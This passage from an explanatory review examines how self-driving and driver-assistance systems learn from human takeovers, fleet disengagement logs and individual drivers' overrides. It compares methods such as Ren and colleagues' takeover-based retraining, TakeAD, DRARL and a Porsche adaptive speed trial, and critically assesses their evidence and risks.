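| Expert Intervention Learning | Also marks the driving just before the exit as bad |
| RLIF | Penalises the last action before the takeover |
| Proxy value propagation | Gives −1 to staying in the lane and +1 to leaving it |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Teaches the policy to leave the lane now and over the next 0.4 seconds |

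Giving the policy the route would solve this case, but it wouldn't help when a driver takes over because a passenger is nervous. Engineers could instead use the classifiers described earlier to filter out irrelevant takeovers first, but they would then depend on the classifiers being right.

A simulator also lets a policy make mistakes that would be unacceptable on a road. Researchers training a policy with proxy value propagation in MetaDrive counted about 77 crashes in 40,000 steps, a little over an hour of simulated driving, even with a person ready to intervene. The policy also changed after every step. An owner would find it hard to supervise a car whose behaviour kept changing, so a manufacturer is more likely to train on stored records and test the result before releasing it.

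The success rates are weak evidence of drivers' preferences because they measure how often the car reached its destination, which practically every driver wants. They don't measure whether the car braked as early as the supervisor would have liked. The students also knew how the researchers would calculate the score, so they may have taught the car to do well on the test rather than to drive the way they do.

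The students' ratings come closer to measuring preference. Asked how well the car complied with their intentions, they gave proxy value propagation an average of 4.8 out of 5 and HG-DAgger 3.0. But any student would give a low rating to a car that kept crashing, so much of the difference may just reflect competence. A better test would have each student supervise five equally competent policies, one trained by each student, without knowing who trained which. If students intervened least with their own policies, the training would have captured some of their individual preferences.

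## Improving driving models from fleet takeover logs

Drivers on public roads take over every day, so carmakers can collect takeovers without recruiting students to intervene with gamepads. The cars save the recordings, engineers use them to retrain the driving model, and every car then gets the same new version in an update. Nobody corrects the new model's new mistakes during this training, so the engineers have to rely on what people did when an older version was driving. The log often doesn't include people's reasons for what they did.

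### Disengagements as a guide to hard cases

At first, researchers used disengagements to find difficult situations, not to change how the car drove. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to steer from video, using 420 hours of driving by 16 Teslas on an early version of Autopilot, and compared its steering with Autopilot's. They capped both steering angles at 10 degrees in either direction, rescaled them to between −1 and 1, and added up the differences over one second (30 frames). A total above 10, or an average gap of about 3.3 degrees, counted as a disagreement.

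The researchers had data on 6,500 disengagements, some started by drivers and some by Autopilot. They tested the software on equal numbers of moments near a disengagement (from five seconds before to one second after) and moments of other driving, and it classified 90.4% correctly. Moments near a disengagement are a much smaller share of ordinary driving. If they made up 1% of it, and the software still misclassified 9.6% of each kind, only about 9% of its alarms would be near a disengagement. That would still help someone choosing which video to study, since only 1% of randomly chosen moments would be near one.

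Fridman and colleagues treated every disengagement as a scene that a human could handle better, which is doubtful because the Cadillac drivers often took over just to leave the highway. The network had also learned from Autopilot's own driving, so a disagreement between the two could show that a scene was unusual but not what the driver would have preferred. The researchers built a version in a Tesla Model S that displayed a warning to the driver when the two disagreed, but they didn't retrain Autopilot.

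### 11,162 takeovers from three Chinese cities

Nine years later, *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used real takeovers to retrain the model that had been driving. It cites *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (Haohan Yang and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026) for the general idea that takeovers give a model feedback on its own driving.

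The model runs on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, supervised by drivers or safety testers. It uses seven cameras and laser sensors to generate 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, then follows the one with the highest confidence score. It replans ten times a second. When someone takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and after. The researchers discarded recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the car's path, which left 11,162 recordings.

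The raw logs mostly record driving mistakes rather than differences in taste. Navigation problems, such as a missed right turn, made up 35.8% of the total, lane changes 33.5%, and obstacles 22.3%. The remaining 8.4% included braking and traffic lights. The Porsche drivers' most common complaint, that the car was going slightly too slowly or too fast, has no category of its own. Drivers who felt that way may have changed the set speed instead, or pressed the accelerator too briefly to trigger a recording.

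The simplest way to use a recording is to train the model to imitate the path the car took. But if the driver takes over two seconds into a six-second path, the model learns to repeat the car's mistake for two seconds before copying the driver's correction for the other four. If the driver took over for no good reason, the model learns to abandon a sensible plan. Ren and colleagues therefore look for a better path to imitate in the seconds before each takeover.

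### Moving the correction earlier

Some of the possible paths come from the driver. The researchers move the recorded correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, a shift of Δ seconds gives

new position at s = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

The subtraction makes the new path start where the car is now.

Suppose a car is approaching a queue at 15 m/s, and the driver takes over after 3 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². The car covers 45 metres before braking and another 22.5 metres while stopping, for a total of 67.5 metres. Shifting the braking 2 seconds earlier makes it start after 1 second, and the car stops after 37.5 metres. This is much safer, but the car brakes just as harshly and stops 30 metres further back. A driver who had started braking two seconds earlier could have stopped in the original place by braking at about 2.1 m/s². Shifting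 can therefore teach the model when to act, but not how gently the driver would have acted with more time.

Some shifted paths are also unusable. On a sharply curved ramp, for example, one can leave the road. The researchers reject a path if its starting speed differs from the car's current speed by more than 5 m/s, or its direction by more than 30 degrees, but these checks don't catch every unusable path.

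The other candidates are the deployed model's 32 proposed paths and three random variations of each, which stretch or shrink the path lengthwise and sideways, typically by about 30%. Shrinking a path lengthwise makes the car go slower throughout, so a shrunk path might suit the driver in the example better than any shifted correction. Including the recorded path, there are 134 candidates in total.

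### Scoring the candidates

A separate neural network, the scorer, gives each candidate a score that depends on the scene. Ren and colleagues train it with two losses. The first trains it to give a high score to the candidate closest to what actually happened:

matching loss = −λ × log(e^(score of the closest candidate) / sum of e^(score) over the candidates)

The sum excludes the recorded path, which would otherwise always be the closest match to itself. The weight λ is 1 in normal driving and after a takeover, but 0.1 in the six seconds before a takeover, when the recorded path is less reliable.

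The second loss applies only in those six seconds:

takeover loss = log(1 + e^(r − a))

Here r is the score of the recorded path, and a is a kind of average of the alternatives' scores (the logarithm of the average of e^(score)). The loss is large when r is well above a, so training lowers the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives' scores.

Suppose there are only three alternatives, with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the recorded path scores 2. The first alternative is closest to the recorded path. Then a is 0.45 and the takeover loss is 1.74. The matching loss is only 0.06 because it has a low weight. If training reduced the recorded path's score to 0, the takeover loss would fall to 0.49.

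In the takeover loss, a takeover counts as evidence against the recorded path but not for any particular alternative. The scorer has to learn what good driving looks like from the matching loss, mainly from what people did after takeovers and what the car did when nobody intervened. Mistakes that a distracted driver missed therefore count as good driving. Several methods that use a live supervisor have the same weakness.

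After training the scorer, the researchers use it to edit the recordings. In the six seconds before a takeover, they replace the recorded path with the best candidate if it scores more than 0.1 higher. Otherwise, they keep the recorded path. In a sample of training data, they replaced the path about 34% of the time. The 0.1 margin is small, because in the matching loss it makes a candidate only about 11% more likely.

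Finally, they use the edited recordings to retrain the parts of the deployed model that propose and choose paths. The scorer doesn't run in the car, so the car needs no extra computing power.

### What retraining achieved

Ren and colleagues tested the resulting model in 596 difficult scenarios, which they rebuilt from takeover recordings not used for training. The software reconstructs each scene in three dimensions and simulates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would detect from any position. This makes the test closed-loop, meaning that the model's actions change the sensor data it receives next. Hardware faults spoiled a few runs, leaving 587 valid scenarios for the main comparison.

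| Situation | Scenarios | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Ren's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| **All** | **587** | **70.87%** | **75.30%** | **81.60%** |

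Even direct imitation helped overall, so the raw recordings are useful, but it failed in five more cut-ins than the deployed model. Late human reactions could explain this, because a driver who takes over after a cut-in has usually waited to see what the car would do. A difference of five in 245 could also be chance.

The full method succeeded in 37 more scenarios than direct imitation. In one test scenario, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The deployed model braked at up to about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained model braked earlier, at up to about 3.8 m/s², and nearly stopped.

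The size of the improvement depends heavily on the settings. With three time shifts instead of five, the success rate was 75.93%, roughly the same as for direct imitation. With five random variations of each path instead of three, it was 78.62%, and with none it was 73.23%. The researchers compared these settings on the same scenarios they used for the main result. If they also used those scenarios to choose the settings, the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

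Training the model directly to get high scores from the scorer gave 77.34%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model may then drift towards paths unlike those the scorer learned to judge. It also helped to limit how many recorded paths they replaced. When they allowed replacements at any time during automated driving, and for any improvement in score, they replaced 78% of the paths and the success rate fell from 81.39% to 79.36%. (These two figures come from a comparison with 591 valid scenarios.)

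Other vehicles in the test follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. If the car brakes early, the vehicle behind won't slow down, and the test may record a crash that a real driver would have avoided. If the car pulls out in front of someone, that person won't brake or swerve in surprise, so the test may miss a danger. This matters most for cut-ins and left turns, where the outcome depends heavily on how people respond to each other.

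To succeed, the model had to produce a valid path and avoid hitting vehicles, people, obstacles and kerbs. Navigation was the most common problem in the training data, but Ren and colleagues mention no check that the car followed its route or made reasonable progress. A car that missed its turn or waited far too long could apparently still succeed.

### When the recorded path counts as the winner

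Many methods learn from pairs of actions or paths in which one is better than the other. A takeover seems to provide such a pair, with the driver's choice as the better one and the model's as the worse. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a driving policy this way. Its loss function is similar to the one in Predictive Preference Learning and falls to zero once the better action is the policy's first choice.

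Ren and colleagues tried a version of this for their scorer, with the recorded path as the winner in each pair. The success rate was 76.31%, slightly below the 77.16% from the matching loss alone and below the 81.39% from their own method.

Pairs cause a problem because the recorded path before a takeover begins with the car's own driving. In the queue example, the winning path would be three seconds of driving towards the queue at full speed, followed by hard braking. The scorer learns to give this path a high score, so fewer such paths are replaced. With pairs, the researchers replaced only 29% of the recorded paths before takeovers, the lowest share of any version they tested.

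Treating the car's plan as the loser is also doubtful. The car makes a new plan every tenth of a second and never carries out most of a six-second plan, so nobody knows whether the full plan would have gone badly.

Preference pairs make more sense in TakeAD because they begin at the takeover. The preferred behavior is what the expert did from then on, so it excludes the earlier mistake. Late takeovers can still cause problems, because the preferred behavior may be only an escape from a bad situation.

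### Takeovers by programs and by people

Liu and colleagues say that a lack of open takeover data has held back research. In TakeAD, they use a rule-based program called PDM-Lite as the expert instead of a person. The program reads the exact positions of other road users from the simulator and takes over for two seconds whenever it predicts a collision or its steering differs too much from the policy's. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same program for TakeVLA, the method in *Learning from Mistakes*.

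In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) replayed a model's failures to safety drivers, who wore virtual-reality headsets and could take over. Zhou and colleagues started with 2,843 disengagements of self-driving cars being tested in Beijing and Guangzhou, and rebuilt representative cases in a simulator. Their DRARL software tries to identify the road user responsible for a takeover.

| Method | Who took over | Where it was tested | Success rate |
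|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and safety testers on real roads | 587 rebuilt scenarios | 70.87% before, 81.60% after |
| TakeAD (Liu and colleagues) | A program in a simulator | 220 simulated routes | 25.35% before, 40.83% after |
| TakeVLA (Gao and colleagues) | The same program | The same 220 routes | 64.84% before, 73.73% after |
| CoReVLA (Fang and colleagues) | Safety drivers in a simulator | A small subset of routes | 20% before, 50% after |
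| DRARL (Zhou and colleagues) | Drivers supervising test cars | Two kinds of rebuilt scenario | 82% and 81%, compared with 55% and 58% for training on replayed logs |

The success rates aren't comparable across all the rows. The 220 routes are from a test called Bench2Drive, in which a car succeeds only if it finishes in time without breaking any rules. The test also gives a driving score out of 100, based on how much of the route the car completes and penalties for infractions. TakeAD raised this score from 61.82 to 71.39, and TakeVLA raised it from 84.79 to 89.72.

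The supervisor in TakeAD and TakeVLA is a program, so it doesn't get distracted or take over because a passenger is nervous. The two papers therefore show that takeovers can improve a driving policy when almost all of them are justified, but they can't show what human drivers want.

The program also uses information that the policy doesn't receive. Gao and colleagues think this is probably why further rounds of training brought smaller gains. Human drivers create the same problem, for example when they brake because of something in the mirror or because they know children often cross at that corner. A model without that information can learn only to brake there sometimes.

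Liu and colleagues trained the policy first to imitate the expert and then to prefer the expert's actions to its own. In the first round, imitation alone raised the success rate from 25.35% to 29.82%, preference training alone raised it to 33.18%, and both together to 34.88%. They repeated the process with new takeovers, and the gains stopped after the fourth round.

### Teaching the seconds before a takeover

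Gao and colleagues found another way to deal with late corrections. Their model takes in a camera image, writes a short description of what it should do and why, and then plans a path to match. There is no expert action to copy before a takeover, but the researchers know why the program is about to take over, so they can label the preceding second with a warning such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". The model learns to write these warnings, and because it has already learned to match its driving to its descriptions, it also starts to slow down earlier.

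The researchers then train the model by trial and error in two-second replays of the same scenes. It loses points for straying from the expert's path and 30 more for each step in which it overlaps with another vehicle. The other vehicles can't react here either, but this affects only the training, because the final test runs in a full simulator.

Their tests separate the effects of these steps. In the first round, the takeovers raised the success rate from 64.84% to 68.52%. The early warnings hardly changed it, but increased the average time to collision with road users ahead from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. After three rounds with every step included, the average time to collision was 8.08 seconds, compared with 7.23 for the original model. The warnings therefore mostly gave the car more room and helped it complete few additional routes. A cautious driver might notice and like the extra room,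 while an impatient one might take over more often.

The share of takeovers in the training data also mattered. The model drove best when about 20% of its examples came from takeovers and the rest from ordinary driving, and worst when all of them came from takeovers. Even a large takeover log needs to be mixed with ordinary driving, because most driving doesn't involve emergencies.

DRARL shows more directly why the seconds before a takeover matter. For each case, Zhou and colleagues build a simulation that starts when the road user responsible for the takeover appears. In some training runs, this road user repeats the behaviour that led to the takeover, such as speeding up to cross the road, and then reacts to the car. In others, it reacts to the car from the point where the unusual behaviour would have begun. With this variation, the policy can train on the difficult moment without memorising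 one sequence of events.

The researchers trained the policy on fewer than 5% of the cases and tested it on all of them. It never collided in the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, and it collided in 6% of those with an overtaking car. A policy trained on plain replays collided in 45% of the first group and 42% of the second. Training worked best when the simulation started at the point where the other road user first did something unexpected. Starting at the moment of takeover brought almost no improvement, because the policy had already gone wrong by then, and starting as early as possible was also less useful.

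Unlike the checks that Ren and colleagues describe, DRARL's pass rate also counts getting stuck as a failure. When the simulation started at a random point, the policy collided with pedestrians and cyclists in only 12% of cases, but it got stuck in another 39%. It passed 49% of cases, compared with 55% for the policy trained on replays, although it would have looked much better than that policy if only collisions counted. DRARL had no collisions and passed 82% of these scenarios, so it seems to have got stuck in the other 18%.

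Two related projects also generate new situations from recorded disengagements. *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022), a forerunner of DRARL, proposed a system that could improve after a single disengagement. *DTCCL* (2025) applies a similar idea to city buses. After each disengagement, a remote computer varies the movements of nearby road users to produce safe and unsafe examples, and the planner learns to distinguish them. This improved planning performance by 48.6% compared with direct retraining.

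### Human caution in the training data

CoReVLA is the only simulator method in the table in which people took over. The drivers saw replays of scenarios in which the model had crashed or got stuck. In one, a pedestrian came out from behind roadside bushes. The original model had accelerated because the road looked clear, while the human driver slowed as soon as the bushes blocked the view. After training on the drivers' corrections, the model also slowed in a different scenario, where a pedestrian ran out in front of a stopped vehicle.

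Slowing down beside bushes is closer to a driving style than an emergency response, so a model can clearly learn human habits from takeovers. But these may not have been the drivers' normal habits. The drivers were watching replays of failures, and their job was to prevent another one. They might drive past the same bushes much faster on the way to work.

Fang and colleagues say that cautious drivers are one reason the model was slower, relative to surrounding traffic, than some other models. But its score on this measure rose from 91 to 145 during retraining, so the drivers' caution didn't make it slower than before. The improvement in success rate is uncertain. If the test subset has ten routes, as its name (Dev10) suggests, the rise from 20% to 50% means completing only three more routes successfully.

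### Competence and taste in a shared model

These results are good evidence that training on takeovers can make a car more competent. But like the success rates in the student experiments, they don't measure whether people like how it drives, so a car could pass all 587 of Ren's scenarios and still handle roundabouts in a way that annoys its owner.

A better test of preferences would give the same drivers the old and new versions on the same roads, without telling them which was which. Researchers could then compare interventions per hour and ask which version the drivers preferred. Ren and colleagues cite a related method, *World Engine*, which generates dangerous situations from fleet logs and reports improvements in tests on real roads. But even a drop in crashes on real roads wouldn't show that drivers preferred the car's speed or following distance.

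Retraining one model for a whole fleet also means deciding whose preferences count. In the Porsche study, drivers asked for more speed in turns about as often as they asked for less. If both groups took over at the same turn, Ren's takeover loss would lower the scores of both recorded paths. The scorer would then have to rely on uninterrupted drives, most of which would probably resemble what the car was already doing.

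Drivers who take over more often contribute more recordings. Of the three drivers who all wanted earlier braking for queues, the two wary ones would add 140 takeovers to a fleet log and the trusting one would add none. The engineers could weight each driver equally, rather than each takeover, but a driver who never takes over would still have no influence on how the car corrects its mistakes.

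## Adapting the car to one driver

Some drivers want more speed in a turn and others want less, so a model shared by a whole fleet can't suit them all, but a car that learns separately from each driver might. *A Survey of Personalization for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Hasenjäger, Heckmann and Wersing, found that researchers working on such cars usually recorded a person's manual driving, fitted a model to it, and had the car imitate the model. This method assumes that people are most comfortable with a car that drives as they do, but the survey found little evidence for that.

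### Whether people like their own driving

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption with 15 students. Each first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they rode through some of the same traffic situations in four automated cars. One replayed their own driving and another replayed a different participant's. The other two drove in styles the researchers had recorded, one aggressive and one defensive. The researchers didn't tell participants that one car copied their driving, and they changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles in the steering so that nobody would recognise the replay.

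On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). Across the four driving tasks, 80% to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving. The defensiveness of their preferred style correlated strongly with that of the style they believed was theirs (0.86). The style they believed was theirs correlated much less with their actual style (0.40).

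The preference for caution didn't hold in the task of passing a slow car. Several participants had left more room than even the defensive car did, and on average people preferred a bolder style than their own. One participant, watching a replay of their own driving, said it left more room than they would have. The experiment was also small, the simulator didn't move, and the main test treated each person's choices in the four tasks as separate evidence.

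In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) focused on steering and used a more realistic simulator on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 rode along rural roads, in dry weather and in rain, with four steering styles. The passive style cut corners less and moved further away from oncoming vehicles.

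| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Replay of the person's own driving | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

Comfort ratings varied much more for the replay than for the passive style (standard deviations of 2.46 and 1.41), so some people probably liked their own driving very much. Participants had four labels to choose from and labelled the replay "similar to mine" only 48% of the time.

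In other experiments, drivers tended to prefer a familiar style. Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016), in *Should my car drive as I do?*, had people overtake manually in a simulator and then supervise a Level 2 car that overtook in different styles. Most preferred their own style or a similar one, though everybody disliked small safety margins combined with high acceleration. *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, which may describe the same experiment, reports that 35 returning drivers compared their own style with four typical ones. Many liked their own, but not in every situation, and the great majority liked certain typical styles. A well-chosen standard setting might therefore satisfy most people without the car having to learn how they drive.

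Age may also affect whether drivers prefer their own style. Hasenjäger and colleagues describe a simulator study in which drivers under 45 tended to prefer their own style, while drivers over 65 found their own less comfortable than other styles. In a study on real roads, where a person secretly drove the "automated" car, both assertive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive ride. In the experiment by Ma and Zhang, defensive drivers took over less from a car that matched their style. But the experiment excluded volunteers with a moderate style, about 30% of those screened, and each participant tried only one car, so no participant compared a matching car with a mismatched one.

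In the largest of these road studies, *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023), 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drove on a German motorway. They drove as they ordinarily would for half of the route, and on the way back they were asked to drive as they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), their ordinary driving averaged 0.38 and their demonstrations averaged 0.36, which was not a significant difference.

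The same people then rode as passengers in a car that scored 0.18. Those whose own style was close to the car's rated its comfort at 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, and those who drove more aggressively rated it at 1.83. Yet 26 of the 42 chose the car's style as one they would want, even though it was much more defensive than what they had demonstrated on average. People may be unable to demonstrate the ride they want because they fall back on their habits when they drive. The participants also seem to know that their driving feels different to a passenger, since they rated their own style as sportier when they imagined how a passenger would describe it (2.90 out of 5, compared with 2.62).

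These findings conflict less than they seem to. Almost everyone dislikes an aggressive car, and cautious drivers tend to like their own style because it is cautious. It is still unclear what aggressive drivers want, but it seems to depend on the manoeuvre and on whether they are passengers or supervising. A driver supervising a Level 2 car is between a passenger and a manual driver, usually not pressing the pedals but still fully responsible. The safest way to learn what that driver wants is from corrections made while the system is on, as Hasenjäger and colleagues also recommend.

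### Learning one place at a time

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the Porsche trial from February 2026, adapted the car's speed to the individual driver. Its algorithm learns a separate speed profile for each stretch of road. Earlier analysis of the commuters' recordings had shown that a driver would repeatedly correct the car at a few particular bends but not at similar ones. A general rule such as "take bends 10% faster" would have made the speed wrong at the bends where the driver was happy with it.

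When a driver keeps speeding up at one bend, the algorithm also doesn't need to determine whether the driver prefers a higher speed or the map has the wrong speed limit, since going faster there solves either problem. But a car that learns by place learns nothing about roads it hasn't driven.

Drivers usually react late and then overcorrect, so the algorithm doesn't copy their corrections directly. Suppose the car slows for a bend, from 16 m/s at the 70-metre mark to 14 m/s at the 100-metre mark. The driver presses the accelerator there and releases it at the 160-metre mark, when the car is going 18 m/s.

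1. **Stretch the correction backwards.** Each recorded position moves back by half its distance from the end of the press:

   new position = old position − 0.5 × (end position − old position)

The start moves back from 100 to 70 metres and the end stays at 160. The start can move by at most three seconds of driving, so that a long press doesn't overwrite too much of the road before it. For safety, the algorithm also stretches less around sharp bends.

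2. **Remove the jump.** The press began at 14 m/s, but the car was doing 16 m/s at the 70-metre mark. The algorithm therefore adds 2 m/s at the start of the stretched section and reduces this addition steadily to zero at the end.

3. **Average the result with the car's own profile**, to allow for overreaction.

4. **Smooth the average** with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits short curves through neighbouring points.

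The result becomes the car's own profile for the next trip. The stretching deals with the same problem as the time shifts Ren and colleagues used on fleet recordings. It follows Expert Intervention Learning in treating the moments just before a takeover as bad driving.

Averaging means that the car approaches the driver's wish in steps. If it takes a bend at 14 m/s and the driver keeps correcting it to 18, the speeds after each correction, before smoothing, are:

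(14 + 18)/2 = 16, then (16 + 18)/2 = 17, then (17 + 18)/2 = 17.5

Each correction halves the remaining difference. A driver who ignores differences below 1.5 m/s would stop pressing once the car reached 17 m/s, leaving it slightly below the speed they want. A driver who wanted 16 but pressed too hard and reached 18 would get exactly the right speed after one correction.

The method works less well for a driver with no fixed target speed. Someone who always drives 2 m/s faster than the speed the car chooses would raise the learned speed by 1 m/s on every trip, and the published algorithm sets no maximum speed to stop this.

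The algorithm treats changes to the set speed differently, copying them in full because a driver who picks a number has specified exactly what speed they want. If the change comes shortly after a new speed limit begins, the algorithm applies it to the whole stretch with that limit.

### Forty-three drivers on a simulated road

The researchers tested the algorithm with 43 regular users of driver assistance in a simulator on a moving platform. Each lap covered a winding 4.5 km country road with a small village and took about three and a half minutes. After two practice laps, everyone drove two laps with the standard function, correcting it whenever they liked, and one lap without intervening. They then rated it and repeated the procedure with the adaptive version, which had already learned from their second standard lap and updated after each further lap with corrections.

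| Measure | Standard | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speed (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Driving time with a pedal pressed | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Driving time with a set-speed change | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Driving time with either | 54.7% | 23.0% |

All these differences were statistically significant. Forty of the 43 drivers preferred the adaptive car's speeds, and 34 gave it the higher overall rating. Most of the reduction in interventions came after a single update. One driver, for example, needed only one round of corrections everywhere except at two places where the speed limit rose.

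The figures for set speed make the improvement look larger than it was. A driver who wanted to go 5 km/h faster through a zone had to enter the change on every standard lap, and the researchers counted the whole time it was active as intervention. Once the adaptive car had learned the change, the same driver at the same speed counted as not intervening, though the car had saved them only a brief movement of a lever. The 46% fall in pedal use is easier to interpret.

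Everyone drove the standard version first, because the adaptive version needed their corrections. They therefore knew the road and the simulator better by the time they drove the adaptive version. The researchers had also told them that the functions would adjust to their preferences in some way, so some drivers may have rated the standard version lower because it didn't adjust.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the trial compared learning with no learning, so it can't show that the car needed to learn from each person individually. The standard function never exceeds the speed limit, and the Porsche commuters mostly wanted to go faster, so a version slightly faster for everyone might have produced much of the same gain. Researchers could test this by also having each participant drive with a profile learned from somebody else, much as Basu and colleagues included another person's style.

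Drivers' comments explain most of the low ratings. The dashboard could show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier correction. Several drivers gave the standard version the higher general rating for this reason, although they preferred the adaptive car's speeds. Others complained that the car had learned an accidental press, which was irritating to undo. Undoing it takes several trips because the car averages each new correction with the speed it has already learned. If a mistaken press raises the speed in a bend from 14 to 16 m/s, braking to 14 on the next trip lowers it only to 15, and braking to 14 again on the trip after that lowers it to 14.5. Each touch of the brake also switches the function off.

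The researchers propose filtering interventions before the car learns from them. A classifier would remove those made outside the system's design domain, and the car would adjust only where a driver had made the same correction on several trips.

### One driver and 223 overtakes

Learning by place can't help with overtaking, because the slow vehicle is somewhere different every time. In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) instead used the traffic situation to predict what a driver wants. They studied overtakes in which the driver steers and adaptive cruise control manages the speed. The system often accelerates too gently, so the driver presses the accelerator to override it.

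One experienced commuter with a lively driving style made three round trips on a French motorway in a Renault. The driver had to leave the speed to the cruise control on the first trip, drove fully manually on the second, and could override the cruise control at will on the third. The researchers kept 140 of the 223 overtakes for training, of which 88 were manual and 52 were overrides.

A clustering algorithm sorted these into three acceleration profiles:

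| Profile | Manual overtakes | Overrides | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 19 | 29 | Starting close behind a slower vehicle |
| Moderate | 8 | 20 | The same, with less acceleration |
| Nearly flat | 61 | 3 | Arriving with enough speed to pass |

The paper gives the strong profile's peak acceleration as about 0.15 m/s². That would add only about 5 km/h in ten seconds, which is oddly gentle for a profile the researchers call aggressive, so the published units may be wrong.

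The software chooses a profile using 11 measurements from before the overtake, such as the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A neural network then adjusts the profile to the situation. The software chose the right profile in 89.3% of the test overtakes, or 25 out of 28 if the test set was a fifth of the data. Always choosing the most common profile would have been right about 46% of the time. The neural network's adjustment reduced the average error by only about 5%, so the three basic profiles captured most of what the software could predict.

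Xu and colleagues also applied the software to situations from the first trip in which this driver would probably have overridden the system. The predicted profiles gained more speed than the cruise control had, but their peak was lower than in the driver's real overrides because the acceleration began earlier. A driver who waits until the system has accelerated too little presses the pedal harder than they would have needed to earlier, so a car that copied only the strength of the press would accelerate too abruptly.

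The researchers excluded every overtake in which the driver left the acceleration to the cruise control, because they held that only a pedal press shows what the driver wants. As a result, the model tends to overestimate how often the driver wants to accelerate hard. Suppose the driver meets 100 similar situations, overrides the system in 30 and is content in the other 70. Software trained only on the 30 would accelerate hard in all 100. The manual overtakes reduce this bias because many of them were gentle, but a person who accelerates briskly when driving manually may still be content with a slower automated car. The software could first predict whether the driver would override the system, and change the car's behaviour only if so. To learn to predict this, it would need the excluded overtakes from the third trip.

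The software has only predicted accelerations so far. Xu and colleagues have started a closed-loop simulator study but give no results from it. With only one driver, they also can't show that the three profiles are personal, since another driver's might look much the same.

### Learning the following gap

The gap to the vehicle ahead is simpler to learn because one number can describe it. Xu and colleagues cite a 2023 system by Zhao and colleagues that uses inverse reinforcement learning and the driver's overrides to update its estimate of the preferred gap during driving. Older projects mostly used evidence other than overrides. Hasenjäger and colleagues describe one that predicted a driver's gap setting from their general driving profile and demographic details, but nobody validated the predictions. Another fitted a model to a person's manual car-following and ran it in a real car in traffic,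 but the researchers didn't report the opinions they collected from participants.

Overrides can mislead software that learns a driver's preferred following gap. In the overtaking study, the driver tended to press the accelerator when close behind a slower vehicle and well below the desired speed. Software that measures only the gap might infer that this driver likes to follow closely, when the driver actually wanted to overtake.

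The pedals also bias the evidence towards shorter gaps. Braking switches the system off, so asking for a longer gap is more inconvenient than asking for a shorter one. In the earlier takeover formula, let bD be 2 for a driver who dislikes overlong and short gaps equally. If the inconvenience is 1 for the accelerator and 3 for the brake, this driver would correct 73% of the overlong gaps and 27% of the short ones. Software that ignored this difference would keep moving the car closer to the vehicle ahead.

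Most cars with adaptive cruise control let drivers choose the gap to the car ahead. Hasenjäger and colleagues point out that a manual setting makes drivers feel in control but takes attention, and works only for things they can understand intuitively. If the car learns from their behaviour instead, drivers don't have to make any effort, but this can leave them unsure what the car is doing. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* cites earlier evidence that people settle on stable preferences if the controls are intuitive. As a sensible compromise, the car could learn a gap from overrides, show it on the screen and ask the driver to confirm it. This would also address the main complaint about the adaptive Porsche function.

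### What the car shouldn't learn

Many of the Porsche commuters' corrections broke the speed limit, so a car that learned from them would please its driver but would also speed without the driver's input. The adaptive function in the simulator could exceed the speed limit displayed on the dashboard, and the trial doesn't show how much of the gain in satisfaction came from speeding.

Accelerating early can take a car well over the limit, even though it looks harmless. If a driver leaving a 50 km/h zone starts accelerating at 1.5 m/s² when the 80 km/h sign is still 50 metres away, the car passes the sign at 67 km/h. If the sign is at the edge of a village, the people in the last few houses would have a car passing at 17 km/h over the limit every morning.

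Other road users bear much of the risk but cannot override the car. Vasile and colleagues calculate stopping distances with a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 m/s². On those assumptions, a car doing 50 km/h stops after 33 metres, where a car doing 60 km/h would still be moving at 38 km/h. The speed the car has learned matters greatly to a pedestrian who steps out at that distance, but the reward function includes only the driver's wishes. It may even leave out passengers, although the evidence suggests that they generally want a gentler ride than drivers give them.

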